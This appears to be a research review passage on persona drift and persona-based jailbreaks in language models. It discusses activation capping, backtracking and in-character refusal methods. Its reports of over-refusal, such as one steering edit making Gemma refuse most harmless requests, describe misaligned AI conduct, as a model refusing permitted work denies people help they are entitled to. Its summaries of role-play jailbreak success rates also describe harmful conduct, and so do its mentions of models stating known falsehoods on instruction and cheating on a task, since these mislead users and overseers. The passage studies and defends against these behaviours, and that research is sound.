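Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even a base model can predict much of the rest. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening word with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, while a later word with a probability of 0.95 gets only 0.05. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the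 reply.

Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but stayed well below that level, and they describe the match as soft. The model probably still learns something from the later tokens of a refusal, but less than from the first ones.

If the same holds for characters, the model should usually drop the captain in its first few words or keep him for the whole reply. This is an extrapolation, since neither group studied role-play. But developers probably have few training examples in which a character starts answering and the Assistant interrupts.

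Developers can add training examples in which the model begins a harmful answer and then refuses. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, and half the time they placed the refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They then tested whether the model would continue a harmful answer when given its first 5 to 40 tokens. It did so in 42.1% to 57.0% of cases before this training and in 2.8% to 4.5% afterwards.

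Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token when an answer has become unsafe, then start again from the beginning. Software hides the old answer from the user, but the model can still read it while writing the new one.

With this method, unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% after the same two stages of training without resets. The model reset in only 0.2% of the safety tests after training on examples of resetting, but in 49.9% after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Since only about 5% of answers were unsafe without resets, many of these resets were probably unnecessary. Resetting delayed the first useful word by about a second on average. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

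A reset would also hide when the model stopped playing the captain. The model might begin a reply as the captain, delete that text and start again as the Assistant, and the user would see only the Assistant's reply. Anyone studying when models break character would need the deleted text as well.

Later methods are designed to discard less of the answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to go back to any point, since discarding several pages over one toxic sentence is excessive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and then the number of tokens to go back.

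Other researchers have tried to make the first attempt safer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of training examples, which raised the suppression of unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 on the researchers' scale. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of training is then spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first words of a refusal.

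However, a response that starts well can still turn harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that, after fine-tuning on harmful examples, a model could strongly favour a refusal at the start and still go on to give harmful help. Similarly, a model that starts speaking as the captain and then apologises as the Assistant could in principle return to the captain two sentences later.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence about hidden states partway through an answer. In its tests, ordinary chat models almost never refused once a long harmful answer was under way, and models trained to recover still refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. But when the researchers reinserted the assistant-start tokens in the middle of the answer, most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time.

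The hidden states at the inserted tokens also separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, while the states at the last word of the answer were much less accurate. A model can therefore keep information about harm while it writes but not use it until something prompts a fresh start. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so their results don't show whether a refusal would have come in a character's voice.

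Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often get such a fresh start. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) distinguishes agents that refuse after reading the task from those that refuse after some steps. Longer contexts increased the share of late refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that an agent may agree to a search that looks harmless and then refuse to take the harmful action. Similarly, a captain might discuss what is in the medicine chest and object only when the user asks about the dose.

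If the model drops the captain role partway through a reply, its states at the assistant-start tokens should still resemble the captain's and score low on the Assistant Axis. The score should then rise within the reply, perhaps at the end of a sentence, and signs of a coming refusal might appear shortly before the rise. Researchers would need a score for each token to see this. Copying only the assistant-start states into another run shouldn't reliably reproduce the break, because the words the model had already written as the captain would help cause it.

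### Over many turns

Models lose some characters gradually. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life, and others consisted of tasks that real users had given to chatbots, such as planning a trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, asked the same test questions at every cut, and compared the answers with those the same model gave without a character.

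The characters' behaviour gradually moved towards the model's default. Their knowledge and style became less convincing, and they more often broke character, for example by calling themselves language models. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the model without a character. By the end, a program found 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing the characters from the model without a character. Refusals of unsafe requests also rose towards the default level.

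The character faded less in larger models, and all the dialogues fit within the models' context windows. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suspect that the growing conversation dilutes the instruction that sets up the character. They found that the character faded faster in the task dialogues, even after accounting for length. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical requests keep a model near the Assistant persona, so the kind of conversation probably matters as well as its length.

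Dialogues this long are rare, and the researchers measured only behaviour. A smooth average also doesn't prove that any single character faded gradually. If 100 captains dropped the role abruptly, one per round, the share still in character would fall in a straight line.

In two published examples, Gemma 3 27B played Lestat for 102 rounds and was then asked what kind of drug crack is. In the interview dialogue, it described itself as a safe and helpful AI assistant and refused, which is a plain break. In the task dialogue, it explained the drug in an ordinary informative style without announcing a change, which looks more like a fade. Both could count as a return to the default.

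The agent Paul failed much more suddenly. When the software left out Paul's instructions, a single automated status check was followed by a failure in all ten sessions, and 15 checks had no greater effect. This counts against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion, that repeated checks had gradually weakened the persona. When the software sent the instructions on every turn, none of 46 tests produced a failure. Even without the instructions, the agent didn't treat Paul as somebody else in any of 20 tests that began with a conversation rich in Paul's personality. Restoring the instructions brought Paul back in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

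Paul's case shows that a long conversation before a break isn't evidence that the length caused it. The conversation could also keep the model in a persona. Correcting the agent rarely brought Paul back. Of 18 agents that seemed to recover after a correction, only one spoke as Paul when asked who was there.

Lu and colleagues tracked a slower return inside a model. They told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its score on the Assistant Axis started low. The score fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when they asked for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After several requests for explanations, the score was back in the Assistant's usual range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones.

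This comes closest to measuring the captain's return, but it covers only one conversation, and the last harmful request differed from the earlier ones. The model may have refused more often because its position had changed or because that request was more objectionable. The even split also shows that being back in the Assistant's range didn't determine whether the model refused. If the repeated runs shared the same history, the model was in the same state before each reply, and chance decided which runs ended in refusal.

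To test whether the captain is fading gradually, researchers could copy a conversation at turns 5, 20 and 50 and ask each copy the same question about the weather. If he is fading, the score at the assistant-start tokens should rise from one copy to the next, and features for immersion should weaken. If he breaks suddenly, the score should stay roughly level and then jump. If the score rises after questions about knots but drops again as soon as the user asks about his childhood, the captain hasn't faded, and the latest message explains most of the change in the score.

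## Keeping or restoring the Assistant, and what it costs

A developer who doesn't want the captain to recommend dangerous remedies can keep the model close to the Assistant persona while it runs, or change the model's behavior so that the captain also refuses. Both approaches reduce harmful answers but can also spoil an innocent conversation with the captain.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues hold a model near the Assistant with a method called activation capping, which puts a floor under its score on the Assistant Axis. When a hidden state scores below the floor, the software adds just enough of the axis to reach it. If h is the hidden state, v is the axis scaled to a length of one and τ is the floor, the new state is

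h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If the score h · v is above the floor τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the minimum is the score minus τ, which is negative, so subtracting it raises the score to exactly τ.

The earlier axis points along (3, −2), which is about (0.83, −0.55) when scaled to length one. With a floor of 1, the average role's state of (1, 3) scores −0.83, which is 1.83 below the floor. Adding 1.83 times the scaled axis moves it to about (2.52, 1.98), which scores 1. The Assistant's average of (4, 1) scores 2.77, so it is left unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would have moved it too.

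Capping changes a state only along the axis. For example, the states (1, 3) and (3, 6) have equal scores, and capping moves them to (2.52, 1.98) and (4.52, 4.98), which are still √13 apart. A captain and a pirate could therefore remain different characters after capping, each somewhat more like the Assistant.

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues tried four percentiles of the scores from 912,000 responses, mostly from characters. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and they say the Assistant's average response falls at about the same point. Since the Assistant is at the high end of the axis, they presumably counted percentiles from that end. Besides affecting characters, capping with a floor near the Assistant's average raises many of the Assistant's own states, especially in languages other than English.

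Capping one layer wasn't enough to be useful. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, at every token. They reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The jailbreaks had worked at least 65.3% of the time without capping, so the capped models still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of them. Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly by their results on these jailbreaks, so the drop might be smaller on new ones.

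Capping hardly changed the models' scores on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a score slightly.

Lu and colleagues also replayed a few troubling conversations with capping turned on. In one, a user became convinced they were discovering a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, the user was withdrawing from other people, and the uncapped model promised to be with them forever. The capped model was still supportive but encouraged them to seek out others.

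These conversations make a good case for capping because nobody had asked for a character, so capping took away nothing the user had requested. But there are only a few of them, and a person or another model was acting as the user.

### What capping might do to role-play

None of the four benchmarks tests how well a model plays a character, and a model that understands emotions well could still be dull in role-play.

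The insider-trading conversation shows that capping doesn't always end role-play. The capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. Lu and colleagues didn't score how convincingly it played him. Anthropic helped build a public demo in which people can chat with a standard model and a capped one, but no later study seems to have compared the two on legitimate role-play. Even a small test would help, with judges comparing capped and uncapped captains' answers to harmless questions without knowing which were which.

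Capping would probably restrict role-play further, because a model's default behaviour already limits its characters. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play the characters in forty existing stories. The models kept up the personas, but the stories still diverged from the originals. The models' default behaviour already included most of what a persona required, and where the two conflicted, the default limited what the character did. For example, a captain might keep his voice and his past but never do anything the Assistant wouldn't.

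Some useful roles require the model to behave unlike the Assistant. For example, developers test chatbots by having another model play the customer, and an unfailingly helpful customer is unrealistic. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) used a direction for the user role to track such models through 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. Their scores on the user role fell as the conversations went on, under all four kinds of instructions. Demographic details raised the average score slightly, but the score then fell more sharply. Enforcing a minimum Assistant score would presumably make it even harder for the model to stay in the user role.

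### When restoring refusal blocks harmless requests

Cruder ways of restoring refusal can have much greater drawbacks. Besides the repair described earlier, Chowdhury and colleagues tried shifting the hidden states at the assistant-start tokens towards their average for prompts without the fictional scenario. When the prompt had a scenario and closing instructions but no persona, this kind of edit raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 59.2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 74.6 in Gemma 2 9B.

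But the scenario edit also raised refusals of benign requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so Gemma must have refused at least 87.4% of them after the edit. A captain who behaved like this would usually turn away a user who asked how to store drinking water, as well as one who asked for the dangerous remedy.

Intervening only when a prompt looks like an attack can limit this side effect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested such a defence on harmless prompts with provocative wording. The defence's detector flagged none of them, so the refusal rate stayed at the original model's 12.0%.

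That defence strengthens refusal and suppresses a persona direction at the same time. In a test at a single layer, role-play attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when the researchers only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when they did both. Suppressing the persona alone removed the character without making the model refuse, which is more evidence that dropping a role and refusing are separate. Strengthening refusal further wasn't a solution, because it made the model produce broken text.

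### Training a model to ignore the character when it judges safety

Training can avoid interventions on hidden states altogether. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, argue that a character should affect how a model talks but not whether it gives dangerous help. If q is a harmful request and p is a character, they want

P(safe reply | p, q) ≈ P(safe reply | q)

for every character. By this standard, the model should be as likely to refuse the dangerous remedy when it plays the captain as when it answers as the Assistant.

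Their method alternates between automatically searching for characters that weaken the model's refusals and training the model against them. The training has three parts. The first teaches the model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones, and the second uses ordinary helpful answers to discourage needless refusals. The third penalises the model for answering a harmful request differently when it plays a character. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's predictions without the character, P, to its predictions with the character, Q.

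Suppose a reply can only be a refusal or an answer. Without a character, the model refuses 95% of the time, but as the captain it refuses only 20% of the time. The penalty is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) ≈ 1.34.

If training raises the captain's refusal rate to 90%, the penalty falls to about 0.02. The model could also reduce the penalty by becoming less safe when it isn't playing a character, so the researchers hold P fixed at each step and let only Q change.

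The trained models were tested with new characters that another search had produced against a different model. Every row of the table is an average over several benchmarks except the last, which comes from a single role-play benchmark.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in character | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
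| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| General ability | 65.0% | 62.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Consistency with the character | 2.833 | 2.823 | 2.692 | 2.632 |

This is a much better tradeoff than the edit that made Gemma refuse nearly everything. Unsafe answers almost disappeared and role-play scores barely changed, but Qwen refused about two-thirds more harmless requests and Llama about two-fifths more.

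The penalty for inconsistency probably explains only part of the drop in unsafe answers. Without it, the rest of the training still reduced them to 9.9% in Qwen and 7.2% in Llama. Showing the models safe and unsafe replies to characters produced most of the drop, and the penalty then removed a good share of the remaining unsafe answers.

The penalty may also train the model to break character. It applies to all of the model's predicted words, not just the decision to refuse, and it favors the words the model would use without a character. "I can't help with that" therefore scores better than the captain's "We turn for port". The role-play benchmark might not reveal this, because a model could play the captain well in harmless scenes and still drop him whenever it refused. Li and colleagues didn't report whether the refusals were in character.

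### Teaching characters to refuse as themselves

Other researchers want the captain to refuse without leaving the story. Staying in character conflicts most with safety when the character's personality favours harm. *Beware of Your Po! Measuring and Mitigating AI Safety Risks* (2025) trained 95 models, each for a particular role, and found that the training made them less safe, especially as villains. It proposed SaRFT, a form of role-play training that also tries to preserve safety. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) instead adjusts the balance between safety and role-play according to how risky each question is for the character being played. For example, a question about poisons might need more caution when the model plays the Joker than when it plays a gardener.

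Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, give the model written guidance before it replies: general safety rules, explanations of how a particular character should refuse, and examples of good replies. One model generates requests meant to make the character fail, and the system uses the failures to improve the guidance. Because the method doesn't retrain the model, it also works on commercial models whose weights outsiders can't change.

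Liao and colleagues want replies that maximise

J = S × C,

where S is a score for safety and C is a score for consistency with the character. Because the two are multiplied, a perfectly safe reply that is completely out of character scores zero. When the captain turns into the Assistant in order to refuse, this formula treats it as a failure.

Their main example is a request for an undetectable poison. Without the guidance, the model refuses in much the same way, mentioning safety or ethics, whether it is playing the musketeer D'Artagnan or the horror villain Freddy Krueger. With the guidance, D'Artagnan dismisses poison as a coward's weapon, and Krueger mocks the user and declines to give a chemistry lesson.

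The table shows the results for two large models. The role-play score comes from ten characters in a public benchmark, and the other two columns give the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Role-play score | Refuses plain harmful requests | Refuses disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.61 | 96.13% | 62.50% |
| Kimi-K2 with guidance | 35.42 | 97.40% | 78.33% |
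| GPT-5.2 | 23.36 | 97.16% | 79.55% |
| GPT-5.2 with guidance | 35.60 | 97.84% | 84.00% |

Both models became better at role-play and refused more often, so the two goals don't always conflict. When Liao and colleagues removed the example replies showing how a character talks, Kimi-K2's role-play score dropped to 26.51, close to where it started, so most of the gain came from those examples. Some of it may reflect the style the benchmark rewards rather than a better understanding of the character.

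The results are less informative about refusal in character. The disguised requests in the table used ciphers or computer code, not a persona, to get past the model. The role-play and refusal scores also come from separate tests, so a model could do well on both even if it dropped its character and refused as the Assistant. The D'Artagnan and Krueger replies show that the method can produce refusals in character, but not how often it does. Liao and colleagues also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests separately.

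Written guidance reportedly beats SaRFT, the earlier training method, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the two approaches because the models differed so much in size. The guidance was used with Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, while the SaRFT models had 7 to 9 billion. Even without guidance, Kimi-K2 refused more of the disguised requests than any of the trained models did.

Refusals in character are also harder to count. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had their judge count a reply as a refusal only if it clearly expressed an unwillingness or inability to answer. Krueger's reply would probably qualify, but a reply from a captain who only sneered at the question and changed the subject would not, even though the user got no help. Training characters to deflect questions might therefore lower the measured refusal rate without making the model less safe.

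### Should the model stay in character when it refuses?

Lu and colleagues want training and steering methods that anchor models more deeply to a coherent persona, while Liao and colleagues treat a return to the Assistant's voice as a defect. Their technical differences reflect a disagreement about what a model should do when someone asks the captain it is playing for something dangerous.

Anchoring covers harms that don't begin with a harmful request. The user who believed they had discovered an AI mind never asked for anything a model would normally refuse. Training the captain to refuse dangerous requests would help little there, but keeping the model near the Assistant did help in the replayed conversation.

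People who write fiction with a model have good reasons to want it to stay in character. If the model is playing a ship's captain and another sailor asks him for poison, the captain can throw the sailor off the bridge, and the story continues. Explaining the model's safety policy would interrupt the story without preventing any more harm.

Staying in character can make a refusal worse for someone who isn't writing fiction. In one example, a user said they wanted to make an enemy suffer. The model, playing Krueger, refused to discuss poison but told the user to use claws instead, and Liao and colleagues labelled the reply as safe. If the user meant it, a plain refusal from the Assistant would have been better than a villain's encouragement to choose another weapon. Similarly, someone whose relative is really ill needs to be told directly to call a doctor.

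So it seems reasonable to let the captain refuse within the story but have the model step out of character when the danger looks real. But the model often has only the user's words to go on, and a novelist and a frightened relative may write much the same thing. A brief aside would only slightly interrupt the novelist, and it could matter a great deal to the relative.

A more basic objection to staying in character is that the model shouldn't hide behind another identity at all. According to the commentary *fable and mythos model welfare*, Claude Mythos 5 objected unusually strongly to being allowed to present itself as a company's persona without saying it was Claude. The commentator had some sympathy with this and asked whether it would be so bad for the model always to identify itself. That would be stricter than Anthropic's existing rule, which lets Claude go by another name.

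### What Anthropic's system cards measure

Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor the Assistant Axis while people use a model, to detect when the model leaves its intended persona. System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, would be a natural place to describe these measurements. Anthropic's recent cards cover related behaviour but discuss personas only unevenly.

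Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system messages asking it to state things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. These might include a claim to be a human shopkeeper, but the finding is about honesty in general, not characters. The card has sections on character traits and the model's internal states, but none of its section headings mentions persona drift or the Assistant Axis.

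Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system messages than Sonnet 4.6. This result is also only partly about role-play, since a harmful system message can tell the model to play a villain or just give it a bad instruction.

Anthropic has used persona vectors on at least one frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 5*, an outside summary of the model's welfare assessment, Anthropic used them along with sparse autoencoder features to study episodes that seemed to follow from distress, such as cheating on a task. This differs from measuring how far a model playing the captain has moved from the Assistant.

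An earlier Anthropic card has a section on sampling from personas other than the Assistant and another titled "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents roleplay and deception in similar ways, an internal lie detector could flag it as lying whenever it plays a captain and describes the character's childhood in Bristol.
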